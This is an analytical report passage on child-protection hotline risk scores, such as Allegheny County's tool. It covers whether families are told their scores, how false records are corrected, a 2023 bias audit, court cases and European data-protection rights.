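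Even then, her challenge would come too late to prevent the visit. Staff usually process a referral in 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, so they decide to investigate before she knows that anyone has called. A successful challenge could still persuade the county to end the investigation early or keep the false record out of the next score.

A wrongly low score is even harder to contest. If it leads staff to close a referral, a young child cannot object, and perhaps only the teacher or grandmother who called will ask why nobody came.

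### Who tells families

In 2019 Allegheny County let only call screeners and their supervisors see the scores, though it was considering a change. In April 2022 it still did not share them with families or their lawyers, according to the Associated Press. The county's current web page about the tool explains how staff use the score but does not mention showing it to families, so the policy has probably not changed.

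Robin Frank, who represents parents in Pittsburgh's family court, told the Associated Press that some clients ask whether the county watches them because they used public assistance, but she cannot answer them. Nico'Lee Biddle, a former contractor for the agency, could read the original report on a family and the decision to investigate, but never saw the score.

*Not magic*, a March 2023 Associated Press article by Ho and Burke, describes Lauren and Andrew Hackney, a couple near Pittsburgh who have developmental disabilities. They took their baby daughter to the hospital after she stopped drinking from her bottles and became dehydrated. Child welfare officials accused them of negligence and placed her in foster care. The Hackneys suspect that the screening tool singled them out because of their disabilities, but officials would not disclose the score. The Justice Department was also examining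 whether the tool had singled them out for that reason.

The score may have made no difference. A screener would probably have sent an investigator to see a malnourished baby in the hospital whatever the software recommended, and the county says investigators never see the score. But the Hackneys have no way to check whether it mattered, and as long as the county stays silent, it can't show that the tool was not to blame.

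In 2022, Douglas County, Colorado, said it would share scores with families who asked. Larimer County, also in Colorado, was testing its tool at the time and planned to share scores if it adopted the tool. Thad Paul, a manager there, called it "unethical not to share the score with families." Larimer was using a tool by April 2024, according to Allegheny County DHS, but it is unclear whether it carried out the plan. Oregon did not share scores from its model, which it has since retired.

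New York City's child protection agency, ACS, does not tell families or their lawyers when its screening model flags a case, The Markup found. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services said that nothing in the evidence lawyers receive for court cases hints at these tools. Several lawyers and parents first heard of the model from The Markup's reporters. A proposed state law, the Digital Fairness Act, would require agencies to tell people when such a tool is used on them and to let them contest the decision.

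### Why agencies keep scores secret

Erin Dalton opposed giving parents their scores because doing so might discourage people from seeking services they need. She ran Allegheny's Department of Human Services at the time and now heads social services in New York City, according to Defector. Her concern is reasonable because a mother who learned that counseling had raised her child's score might stop going.

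But the questions from Frank's clients show that secrecy does not prevent that fear. Washington interviewed New York parents who were reported to the hotline after they sought help, for example with domestic violence or signs of postpartum depression. An agency that does not want to discourage people from using services could stop counting that use in the score.

Bruce Noel, who oversaw Allegheny's call screeners, told the Associated Press he was torn about sharing scores because the tool is so complex. But a parent does not need the formula to spot an error. The mother in Pittsburgh could spot the mistake from a summary such as "three reports since last spring and a stay in the county jail."

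Some agencies might struggle to provide even that. A Larimer County spokeswoman told Ho and Burke that the county did not know the tool's variables and weights because the developers held them. Brandon Nichols, who directs Los Angeles County's child protection agency, said the agency lacked the expertise to understand how its tool worked. The developers replied that they publish a description of the data fields wherever a county has fully adopted one of their models. Researchers can use that description to study the model, but it does not tell a parent which entries the software found under her name.

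The county's strongest argument for withholding scores is that they could influence court cases. Frank recalled a judge who demanded a family's score, and the county resisted for that reason. A judge might well treat a score of 19 as evidence against a parent, though it only ranks her child against others with different records. The county could still tell the parent and her lawyer the score, and lawmakers could bar both sides from using it as evidence.

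Secrecy may not have kept scores out of court. Frank says she heard a social worker discuss a mother's score at a hearing around 2018. County officials could not imagine how that could happen, and she has no way to prove it.

The county also limits who can see the scores, to reduce stigma. That is a good reason to keep them from a child's school or a caseworker who is about to meet the family, but not from the family itself.

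Dalton also pointed to the safeguards in court, which many investigated families never reach. Brian Chor, a child welfare researcher at the University of Chicago, considers the earlier decision to investigate the most important one, because contact with an investigator raises the chance that a child will be removed.

In New York, ACS gave a different reason when it refused a public records request for its algorithm, citing an exemption for records that "could endanger the life or safety of any person." The Markup has since obtained the agency's internal audit and information about the algorithm's 279 variables through a records request. Researchers can now partly examine the system, but parents still cannot learn whether it flagged them.

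### Correcting the records

A false entry should be the easiest problem to fix. If the other woman's jail record raised the mother's score, removing it would lower the next one. But the Data Warehouse draws on 21 sources, so the mother might have to persuade the jail or a health agency to correct an error, instead of the child protection office. Errors can also last a long time. Colorado's public benefits database has had systematic errors for decades, according to the ACLU, and at least one county there uses it for a similar screening tool.

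Parents cannot report a score that looks wrong, as Allegheny's staff can, because they never see it.

A correction does not help when an entry is accurate but misleading. Jasmine Mitchell, a student in Brooklyn, told The Markup that ACS investigated her twice and found nothing either time. She blames an angry ex-boyfriend for the first report and a former business partner for the second. New York's model uses the number of calls about a child and their length in minutes. Mitchell cannot ask ACS to delete the calls as false, because somebody did make them. She would need the agency to record that they were unfounded, and the model to take that into account.

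Records can also be out of date. Karlena Hamblin, who grew up in foster care in New York and whose son entered it in 2017, showed The Markup summaries of her meetings with ACS. The summaries list past psychiatric diagnoses, but also state that she "advocates well for herself and her children" and has support from relatives and friends. The model uses information about caretakers' mental health. Hamblin cannot find out whether it scored her, or whether it gave any weight to her progress since those diagnoses.

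### When no change would lower the score

Computer scientists use "recourse" in a more technical sense than lawyers do. For some it only means that a person can get an explanation of an automated result. Others mean that she can change the result, and they look for the smallest change in her features that would move the score below a threshold. Let x be the family's features now, f(x) its score and t the threshold. Recourse is then the set of features x′ that solves

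minimize cost(x, x′), subject to f(x′) < t and x′ in A(x).

The cost measures how hard the change would be. A(x) is the set of situations that the family could actually reach from its current one. For example, a person refused a loan may be able to pay off a credit card and apply again. If nothing in A(x) brings the score below t, the family has no recourse in this sense.

Suppose a simple model adds up four inputs, and the software recommends an investigation by default when the total is 2.00 or more:

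| Input | Family's record | Adds to total |
|---|---|---|
| Reports in the past 18 months (0.25 each) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Parent was ever in the county jail | Yes | 0.60 |
| A child was ever on juvenile probation | Yes | 0.50 |
| Parent ever used public mental health services | Yes | 0.30 |
| **Total** | | **2.15** |

The total must fall by more than 0.15. One fewer report would be enough, bringing it down to 1.90, and erasing any of the other entries would also work. But all four inputs describe past events, which the parent cannot change now. If the entries are accurate, the only member of A(x) is the family's present situation, so the problem has no solution.

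If nobody reports the family for 18 months, the old reports stop counting and the total falls to 1.40. The other three entries are permanent, so three new reports would put this family back over the threshold, while a family with none of those entries would need eight. The parent also cannot stop others from making reports.

A model can offer recourse and still do harm, because a change within a parent's power may be a bad one. Suppose the developers counted only current mental health treatment, with the same weight. The parent could then lower the total to 1.85 by stopping treatment. Before developers add an input that families can change, they should ask whether changing it would be good for the child.

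The example also weakens one possible argument for keeping the inputs secret, that parents who knew them would manipulate their scores. Parents can do little to manipulate a score when most of its inputs are past events.

Allegheny labels a household by its highest-scoring child, so a report about a five-year-old can lead to a high-risk label based on a 15-year-old sibling's records. To get below the cutoff, the parents would need to know which child's records had raised the score.

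### The 2023 audit of Allegheny's tool

The ACLU asked the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a nonprofit, to find out whether Allegheny's tool could discriminate against parents with disabilities, according to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*. The county supplied the model's weights, anonymized referrals from 2010 to 2014 with about 800 variables for each family, and three months of records from early 2021. The researchers mainly studied the version in use in July 2021, which the county had replaced by the time they published.

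They argue that the tool leaves some families "marked in perpetuity" because it uses inputs that record whether something ever happened. A parent who spent one night in the county jail keeps that mark even if prosecutors dropped the charge. Among referred households with at least one Black member, 65 percent had someone with a jail record, compared with 40 percent of other households. The figures for juvenile probation were 27 and 9 percent.

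These marks are more common in large households because one member's record is enough to mark the whole household. Among referrals that involved five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4 percent of Black households and 30 percent of others, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. When the researchers refitted the model without the permanent marks, the gap shrank to 15.6 points, so removing them would close only about a tenth of it. The better argument for removing them is that families cannot escape them and the model is almost as accurate without them.

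The county wrote in 2019 that every factor in the model had significant predictive power. This is compatible with the audit, because an input can predict removal by itself but add almost nothing once the model has the other inputs. For example, a parent's jail record may add little if the model already counts the family's earlier reports.

The version that the researchers studied also had three inputs on behavioral health, which covers mental health and addiction treatment. Two record whether the child and the alleged perpetrator have any history in the county's behavioral health database, and the third records how long ago a parent last used those services. When the researchers compared people who differed only on the input about the alleged perpetrator's history, those with a history scored 0 to 3 points higher. Three points would raise a 15 to an 18, the cutoff for a default investigation.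 Refitting the model without behavioral health data hardly changed its accuracy.

The effect depends partly on money, because two parents with the same diagnosis can get different scores if one used public treatment and the other private.

These findings describe what the software would recommend, which supervisors can override. Some of the criticism also goes too far. For example, HRDAG's summary lists race among the inputs, but the county says it left race out, and the audit's own figures concern inputs that correlate with race.

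The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none when it published. It later wrote in an article about the audit that neither the county nor the tool's designers ever responded. A county spokesman declined to answer the Associated Press's questions about the ACLU's criticism, citing a policy of not commenting on legal matters.

The county defended its use of disability data to the Associated Press, saying it counted Supplemental Security Income, a federal benefit for people with disabilities, partly because children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect. It added that parents with disabilities may need more support. Officials have also said that the algorithm uses only data that social workers can already see.

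The first argument may justify counting a child's disability, but not a parent's. Traci LaLiberte, a University of Minnesota expert on disability and child welfare, told the reporters that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children at higher rates. The second is a reason to offer such parents help, not to investigate them. On the third, a social worker who sees an old treatment record can ask how the parent is doing now, but the model treats the record the same way regardless of how the parent is doing.

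### What parents and frontline workers asked for

*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (Stapleton, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes seven online workshops on predictive models with 35 people who had experience of child protection. The participants included 14 parents whom child protection agencies had investigated or otherwise affected, as well as caseworkers, managers and lawyers. The researchers explained how the models work, asked participants for pros and cons, and then had them propose changes to the models or to child protection itself.

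Of the 32 participants who answered a survey question, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. A parent worried that families would have to fight a computer system as well as the agency. Workers expected to get the blame if they disagreed with a score and a child later died. A few participants thought the models could reduce individual workers' bias while larger reforms were under way.

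The participants did not represent all affected families. The researchers recruited mainly through their own contacts and an organization for affected parents. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, and only one had been in foster care as a child. Some former foster children might worry more about agencies failing to notice children in danger.

The participants wanted strict rules on the use of data and scores if agencies keep using models. They asked for evaluations before launch and regularly afterward, and for families to have a real say in decisions about policy and technology. Many objected to the use of postal codes and demographic data, because living near families with open cases is not evidence about an individual parent. Participants also wanted models to take into account what families do well.

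Several participants asked for data about the agency as well as the parents. One, who runs a private child welfare agency and grew up in foster care, said that six open cases mean the system failed to help a family six times. A screener who sees six cases in the record may conclude that the parents are the problem. If the record also showed which services the family received in each case, the screener could ask whether the family had ever received suitable help.

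Some of the participants' ideas would give parents more power to contest decisions. They suggested collecting data on families who had successfully fought an agency and using it to advise others. They also wanted data that parents' advocates could use to check an agency's claims. Another proposal was a tool to help teachers and doctors decide when a family needs a service instead of a report.

Participants disagreed about using models to offer help. Some wanted to use them to give families priority for child care, housing or money, but others feared this would bring more families to the agency's attention. One parent said communities hide their struggles instead of asking for support. Dalton gave the same fear as a reason for secrecy, but the participants blamed the surveillance itself rather than what parents learn about it.

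According to Stapleton and colleagues, an earlier study by Brown and colleagues (2019) was done with a child protection agency that was developing a model, and asked workers and community members narrower questions about particular design choices. Those participants also distrusted biased workers and biased data, and objected to the system as a whole. Because they raised similar objections in workshops run with an agency, the objections in the 2022 study are less likely to have come only from how its researchers chose and questioned participants.

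In its 2024 review, Allegheny County DHS wrote that the concerns raised in the 2022 workshops did not appear justified. It noted that participants had not seen evidence that its tool and others had narrowed racial gaps, and that some comments were about child protection in general. This is a fair reply to the claim that models always widen those gaps, but it does not address the view that investigations punish poverty, or that agencies should give families the money they spend on models.

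Some participants wanted no model at all and instead proposed better hiring, training and working conditions, team decisions, changes to the law and cash for families. Some considered structured questionnaires as a substitute, and some wanted to abolish the child welfare system. Telling these parents their scores would not resolve their objection, because they dispute the agency's right to score them. Stapleton and colleagues point to a type of local law that requires elected representatives to approve government data systems and surveillance technologies, which could let such parents be heard before an agency adopts a model.

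## Appeals, complaints and lawsuits in the United States

American law protects parents more strongly the further a child protection case goes. Parents can contest a removal before a judge. If an agency lists them as abusers, they can usually ask for a hearing. But if a screener sends an investigator to their home, they can rarely contest that decision, even afterward. A score at the hotline directly affects only the decisions in the first two rows of this table:

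| Decision | What the family can usually do | Effect of the hotline score |
|---|---|---|
| Close the referral | Nothing, and the child may not know of it | Direct |
| Investigate | Nothing | Direct |
| Enter the home | Refuse, unless there is a court order or an emergency | Only by prompting the visit |
| Remove the child | Contest it before a judge | Only by prompting the visit |
| Find that abuse or neglect took place | Ask for a review or hearing, then go to court | Only by prompting the visit |

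### The decision to investigate

The law treats an investigation as a way of gathering facts. The agency has not yet made a finding or taken anything away, so there is no ruling to appeal. States also set a low threshold for hotline reports, as Haim and Vaithianathan note, so a parent would struggle to show that a report did not justify a visit. A hearing before the visit would also delay help for a child in danger and warn anyone who was hurting the child. A review after an investigation has found nothing would not carry those risks. It would take only staff time, and it could correct a false record before the next call.

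Parents can limit what an investigator does. Since 2023, Texas has had to tell parents in writing that they may refuse to be interviewed and may have a lawyer at an interview, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). New York City's child protection agency, ACS, says that parents may refuse to let caseworkers in and that, since 2023, it has told them so at the first meeting.

*Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the city by Katie Valdez, a mother of young children in Manhattan. The suit alleges that caseworkers from the Administration for Children's Services (ACS) visited the family dozens of times between August 2023 and September 2024, questioned the children and searched their bodies. The visits followed calls from her former partner, who pleaded guilty in 2025 to filing false reports. According to agency records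 cited in the suit, a supervisor suspected a malicious call during the first investigation, but the visits ended only when the former partner stopped calling. ACS never substantiated any allegation against Valdez.

ACS says state law requires it to evaluate the home after every report, with no exception for reports that may be false. It refers suspected false reports to prosecutors after the investigation ends. The caller can then be punished, but the family still has to go through the home visits.

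Valdez let the caseworkers in because she was afraid of losing her children. According to her suit, ACS makes about 50,000 home visits a year and asks for fewer than 100 court orders. The agency says it seeks an order only when a parent refuses entry and there is probable cause to believe that a child is in imminent danger. A parent who refused might therefore often keep caseworkers out, but few would dare to refuse. Refusing also doesn't remove the record that the call created. If New York's model scored this family, the father's false reports would have been among its inputs.

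Courts have occasionally stopped investigations when families challenged a general policy instead of a decision about one household. In 2022, families of transgender adolescents in Texas sued over investigations that rested only on an allegation that parents had sought gender-affirming medical care. Injunctions blocked such investigations for almost four years, until the Texas Supreme Court (2026) vacated the injunctions in April 2026. The plaintiffs no longer needed them, partly because the state had permanently closed its investigations, according to ACLU of Texas' *Doe v. Abbott and PFLAG v. Abbott*.

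Allegheny County's default to investigate high-scoring families is also a general policy, so it may be easier to challenge than a single screener's judgment. But families in Allegheny do not know their scores, whereas the Texas parents knew why they were being investigated. The county could also argue that the default does not determine whether a family is investigated, because supervisors can override it.

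### Removal by a court

A judge who reviews a removal relies on what the agency files. The case of Temecia and Rodney Jackson, a Dallas-area couple, involved an error much like the one critics of risk scores worry about. ACLU of Texas' *Plaintiffs' Original Petition for Declaratory Judgment* gives the parents' account.

In March 2023, the Jacksons' pediatrician reported them for medical neglect because they were treating their newborn daughter Mila's jaundice at home with a midwife instead of taking her to a hospital. He gave the state another woman's name as the mother. The investigator's application for a court order used that name and described the other woman's history, including the removal of her own child. A court granted the order, and officers took Mila on March 28. The state filed a corrected statement two days later. On April 6, the judge postponed the first hearing by two weeks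 without letting the parents or their lawyer speak. On April 20, the state dropped the case and returned Mila.

Neither the investigator nor the judge noticed that the record belonged to another woman, although both had the documents. The Jacksons noticed the mistake as soon as they received the papers, because the name was wrong. If the same mix-up had raised a hotline score, there would have been no document to show them.

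Courts give the closest scrutiny to permanent loss of parental rights. In June 2026, the Texas Supreme Court ruled against the state in two such cases. In one, it found the evidence of endangerment sufficient against one parent but not the other.

Legislators can protect more families than courts can by changing the standard that agencies must meet. In 2017 Texas made it harder to remove children merely because their families were poor, and in 2021 it narrowed its definition of neglect from "substantial risk" to "immediate harm." Removals fell from 19,070 in 2016 to 10,011 in 2025, though other changes may account for part of the fall. Vicki Spriggs, who heads a group of volunteer advocates for children, fears that the higher standard could leave more children at risk as federal cuts strain poor families.

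Changes like these also affect predictive models, most of which predict removal. A model fitted to Texas removals before 2017 would now overstate most families' chance of losing a child. It might still rank families in roughly the right order, but its percentages would mislead workers.

### Findings and registries

Many states keep a central registry, a list of people whom the agency has found to have abused or neglected a child. Employers often check these lists, so a parent can lose a job because of a listing long after the investigation ends.

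Two weeks after Texas returned Mila, it wrote to the Jacksons that it had "reason to believe" they had medically neglected her and would put them on the registry. They asked for a review the next day but did not get a hearing for almost nine months. In March 2024 the reviewer changed the finding to "unable to determine." This took them off the registry but left a record that schools, doctors' offices and the police could see. The Jacksons could have taken their challenge further if the reviewer had upheld the original finding, but they could not appeal the new one because the state regarded it as favorable.

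They also could not learn the reviewer's reasons without the case file, which their lawyers received a year later by court order. According to the petition, the reviewer had written that there was not enough evidence of neglect and that the Jacksons had a right to treat Mila at home under the midwife's supervision.

The Jacksons sued in April 2025 (ACLU of Texas, *Jackson v. Texas Department of Family and Protective Services*, 2025). They challenged the rule that let the state list people before hearing from them, and the rule that created the "unable to determine" category. In late June 2026, Judge Catherine Mauzy ruled in their favor, finding that the state had violated their right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. The state maintains that its process is working as it should (Osibamowo, *Texas took this Dallas couple's newborn baby for 3 weeks*, 2026). No appeal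 had been reported by early December 2026.

A higher court might disagree. In a case that arose from a custody fight, a judge of the Texas Court of Appeals (2009) called the registry process "ill-conceived" because people had no real means to contest a listing, but did not think it violated the Constitution. Judges may also have limited power to review the evidence. In a brief, the Texas Department of Family and Protective Services (2025) argued that a trial judge who had overturned a registry finding had wrongly substituted their own view of the evidence for the agency's.

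Neither the Jackson case nor the Valdez case is known to have involved a risk score. A registry hearing would be a poor place to dispute a score, because the hearing officer decides whether the parent abused or neglected a child, not whether the agency had good reason to visit. A parent who wins the hearing may still have the investigation on file, and that record could raise a later score.

### K.W. v. Armstrong: an algorithm in court

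American courts have said more about algorithms that set public benefits than about those used in child protection. The lawsuit *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in Idaho in 2012, concerns adults with developmental disabilities who qualify for publicly funded institutional care but receive care at home instead. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, pays for their home care up to an annual limit for each person.

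Software calculated the limit. An assessor visited the person, filled in a form about needs such as feeding and nursing, and typed the answers into a computer. For one plaintiff, the program started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, for a total of $30,167.94 before adjustments for her other needs.

When Idaho cut many of these budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why. The state called its reasons "trade secrets," according to ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal judge blocked the cuts, and an appeals court upheld that order in 2015. The appeals court read the Medicaid Act as requiring a notice to give the reasons for an intended action, according to Willamette Law Online's *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015). ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* describes another order that gave participants copies of their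 calculations and the formulas behind them.

The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, 2016) lists serious faults that the plaintiffs found once they could examine the tool. The state had started with 3,512 records but used only 733, about one in five, because the rest had errors or gaps. One record gave a person a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for 10 to 15 percent of participants, but they had never checked the actual number. A manager testified that, on legal advice, the state stopped testing the tool during the lawsuit.

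Human reviewers had caught some of the errors before the state ended the review process. When staff reconsidered a budget, they raised it 62 percent of the time. This does not show that most budgets were too low, since people with the worst budgets were probably the most likely to ask for a review.

The appeals that remained did not work well. A manager could raise a budget only if the person's "health and safety" required it, a phrase that no rule defined. People who lost were not told why. A hearing officer could send a case back but could not change the budget. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian, and the state did not pay anyone specifically to help them appeal.

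Participants also could not use the assessor's scoring booklet as evidence, because its publisher feared that disclosure would reduce sales and allow coaching. Yet the assessor copied the scores by hand, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

The judge held that the tool's unreliability arbitrarily deprived people of their benefits. He ordered the state to work with the plaintiffs' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The state also had to write down the standard for appeals, give reasons for denials, find a competent helper for each person who appealed, and let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet. He noted that a protective order, which limits who may see a document, could address the publisher's concerns. Child protection agencies that fear misuse of scores could also use protective orders.

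He reached these conclusions by applying a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 Supreme Court case. The court weighs the person's interest, the risk of a mistake together with the value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

The plaintiffs' win did not lead to a quick fix. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho approved a settlement in January 2017 that required a new tool. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says Medicaid will train and pay people to help with appeals. A replacement was due in June 2022, but the plaintiffs' lawyers raised new concerns that spring, according to a document published by the Idaho Legislature (2026). In 2024, the court appointed a special master, an outside expert who oversees compliance. In November 2025, almost 14 years after the suit began, the ACLU of Idaho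 wrote that the state still had not put a fair system in place.

### Why the Idaho ruling does not settle hotline cases

The plaintiffs in Idaho won because the law treats benefits that a person already receives as a kind of property, which the state may not reduce without fair procedure. An investigation does not take away such property. Parents have a constitutional interest in keeping custody of their children, but that interest is strongest when the state tries to remove a child, not when a screener opens a file. The Medicaid Act's notice rules do not apply to a hotline either.

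The software also played a larger part in Idaho, where it set the budget and a person could change the amount only on appeal. At a hotline, a supervisor approves each decision before it takes effect. An agency would argue that this supervisor is the safeguard, so evidence about how well supervisors catch wrong scores is useful legally as well as practically.

Idaho could explain a cut months before it took effect, but a hotline cannot notify a parent and wait for an answer while a child may be in danger. This objection to notice is much weaker after the investigation. If a court accepted that a family's privacy deserved protection, the *Mathews* test might favor telling parents afterward which records had raised their score, since this would place little burden on the agency and could expose mistakes. The argument for disclosure would be stronger still if the agency used the score to make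 a finding or seek a removal.

An agency could decide now, without waiting for a court, to test its model every year, give parents reasons they can respond to, and let someone with authority correct the result.

### Discrimination complaints

Civil rights complaints are one of the few ways to challenge the screening decision itself. Federal disability law covers a public agency's services and activities generally, so a parent does not first have to show that the agency took away a benefit or a child.

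Several people or groups filed such complaints about Allegheny's tool in the fall of 2022, according to an Associated Press story that WESA (2023) published. Two sources said that lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had urged them to complain formally that the tool might entrench discrimination against parents with disabilities or mental illness. A third said the same lawyers had spoken with them that November. No outcome appears to have become public. Neither the lack of a public outcome nor the lawyers' interest shows whether the tool discriminates.

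A complaint can lead to a finding against an agency. The Justice Department (2024) concluded that Arizona's child protection agency discriminated against parents with disabilities, and wrote that the agency's concerns about one mother came from "stereotypes and speculation" rather than anything specific she had done. A model that adds points to a parent's score for an old treatment record, regardless of how the parent is doing now, is open to a similar criticism. But investigators would have to work out how much the record affected the score and whether the score affected what staff did.

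The government decides whether to pursue a complaint, and the family cannot force it to finish. Complainants also need evidence. The ACLU's 2023 audit used data on thousands of referrals to show how the tool used disability records. An individual parent who did not know the score could not have shown this.

### Ombudsmen and new state laws

An ombudsman is an official who investigates complaints about an agency and can usually recommend changes but not order them. A parent can go to one without a lawyer or a legal claim. If state law lets the ombudsman read confidential files, the ombudsman could check whether a score was based on another person's record, even where the parent is not allowed to see the score.

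Florida has opened a complaint office for parents under investigation. Andrew Brown of the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, told The Texas Tribune that he would like a similar office under the Texas attorney general, but first wants to see the results of a state review of the child protection agency. Leaders of both chambers of the Texas legislature have made the treatment of investigated parents a priority for the session beginning in January 2027.

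An office for parents will hear mostly from people who object to an investigation. If staff close a child's referral, someone must also be able to complain on the child's behalf. Otherwise, the office's advice will tend toward fewer visits.

Other recent changes give parents more leverage. In 2025, Texas voters added parental rights to the state constitution. In December 2025, New York's governor signed a law that requires hotline callers to give their names and contact details, which are kept confidential. This may deter people like Valdez's former partner, although he could still have called under his own name, and it may also deter a frightened neighbor who has seen something serious. Unlike New York's proposed Digital Fairness Act, neither measure requires an agency to disclose a risk score.

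### When staff wrongly close a report

When staff wrongly close a report, the child has fewer options than an investigated parent. The child may be a baby, and the adults at home may be the danger. If the child is later hurt, a relative or guardian can sue, but the U.S. Supreme Court largely ruled out the main constitutional claim in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989).

A Wisconsin county received reports that Joshua DeShaney's father was abusing him. It took temporary custody of Joshua after he was treated in a hospital, then returned him to his father. A caseworker visited monthly and recorded suspicious injuries but did not remove him. In 1984, when Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. Joshua and his mother sued the county for depriving him of his liberty without due process.

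The Court ruled against them by six votes to three. The majority reasoned that the Due Process Clause limits what the state does to people and generally does not require it to protect them from each other. That duty arises when the state takes a person into custody, as in a prison, because the person can no longer seek help elsewhere. Joshua was in his father's custody when he was hurt, and the county had left him no worse off than if it had never acted. In dissent, Justice William Brennan argued that Wisconsin had told citizens to report their suspicions to the county, so other people would assume the county was handling the matter.

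Brennan's point applies closely to a hotline. A teacher who has reported a pupil may stop worrying because she thinks professionals are now watching. But under the majority's rule, a child whom nobody visited has an even weaker claim than Joshua, whom a caseworker saw repeatedly. This would probably still be true if the software had closed the referral because of a low score, since the child would be in the same danger as if the teacher had never called.

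Two other kinds of claim remain. The majority noted that a state may not selectively deny protection to disfavored minorities, but a plaintiff would generally have to prove discriminatory intent, which is hard when the decision began with a statistical model. States may also allow ordinary negligence suits, but many shield agencies and their staff from them. If a suit goes ahead, the child's lawyer could cite a high score that staff disregarded, or the agency's lawyer could cite a low one. This gives staff another reason to follow the score even when they doubt it.

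The person who made the report is better placed to act before harm occurs. If staff close the hungry pupil's referral, his teacher can call again, ask for a supervisor, or call the police if he seems to be in immediate danger. States differ on whether they tell her the decision, and if she doesn't learn of it, she has no reason to challenge it. An agency could tell teachers and doctors when it closes their referrals and let them ask for a second person to review the decision. Without that right, the teacher's only form of appeal is to call again. A new call can add facts, but it also lengthens the record the model uses.

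Some rules trigger another review without anyone requesting it. In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, state law makes a referral eligible for a screening team if, in the past 12 months, staff anywhere in the state have closed two or more reports or there have been three or more investigations or assessments. A referral is also eligible if an adult in the home has certain criminal convictions, or if a child there is under six or has a disability. A hotline supervisor consults a colleague and handles the roughly 25 percent of calls that do not go to a team.

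A rule like this does not depend on a model, and it would address the complaint that Kentucky's hotline fails to link repeated reports. It works only if the software matches reports about the same child, and it cannot help a child who is badly hurt after the first closed call. Three calls could also come from either a worried teacher or a vindictive former partner, so the team has to work out which, and may have to consider more than the number of calls.

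## European rights and the Dutch childcare benefits case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives parents the right to ask a public agency for the personal data it holds about them without waiting for a hearing or a lawsuit. A newer law, the AI Act, adds duties for agencies that use certain kinds of software. The Danish municipality of Gladsaxe had a child protection model ready in 2018, and Norrtälje in Sweden began using one on referrals in 2020. How much the two laws would help a family with a high score depends largely on what staff do with the score.

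### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is a general prohibition, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An explanatory passage in the regulation adds that such a measure "should not concern a child."

The prohibition does not apply if the automated decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorizes the decision and protects the people it affects. Only the last exception could plausibly cover a child protection hotline. Decisions based on health data face further limits, which would matter for a model that uses data on a parent's mental health treatment.

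In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) weakened the reply most agencies would give, that their decisions are not solely automated because a supervisor approves each one. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay loans. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

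The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, it reasoned, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not be making the decision and the lender would not know how the score was produced. Parents in Larimer County, Colorado, could have faced the same problem, since the county said that its developers held the variables and weights.

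The ruling depended on the referring German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases." Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that this finding made the score count as a decision.

A European court would therefore need evidence about how screeners use the score. In Allegheny, a parent's lawyer could argue that staff draw strongly on the score because they follow four defaults in five. The county could reply that overriding one default in five is far from following the score in "almost all cases," and that many of the other decisions would have been the same without it. In Douglas County, where high scores rarely changed a decision, the parent's argument would almost certainly fail. No ruling on a child protection score has settled how much reliance counts as drawing strongly on it.

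A child could also rely on Article 22. If software closes a referral because of a low score and the supervisor approves the closure by habit, the child gets no visit, which may affect the child as much as an investigation affects the parents. But, as in the United States, an adult would have to learn of the closure and then act for the child.

Under the rule, the more genuinely staff review the scores, the weaker a family's claim to the explanation that comes with an automated decision. An agency whose staff genuinely review the scores may therefore have to give the family less information than one whose staff approve everything.

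### What the agency has to explain

When Article 22 applies, the agency must give the person "meaningful information about the logic involved." The CJEU explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment had rated her not creditworthy. The credit company then gave her information suggesting her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

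The court ruled that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. She had to be able to understand which of her data the company had used. The court suggested that telling a person how much the result would have changed with different data might be enough.

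For the invented family whose total was just over the threshold, such an explanation could be just a list of the four entries the software counted and a note that one fewer report would have changed the recommendation. That would be enough for a mother to spot an entry that was not hers.

If the agency persuades a court that its staff decide independently, the mother loses her claim to this explanation. She keeps the ordinary right of access, which lets her check that her data are correct and lawfully used. The CJEU treats a credit profile generated by a company as personal data that the person can obtain, and the same reasoning should apply to a risk score. The mother can then ask the agency to correct or erase false entries, complain to the data protection authority, or sue. These rights seem more useful for fixing a wrong jail record than any American procedure for contesting a screening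 decision.

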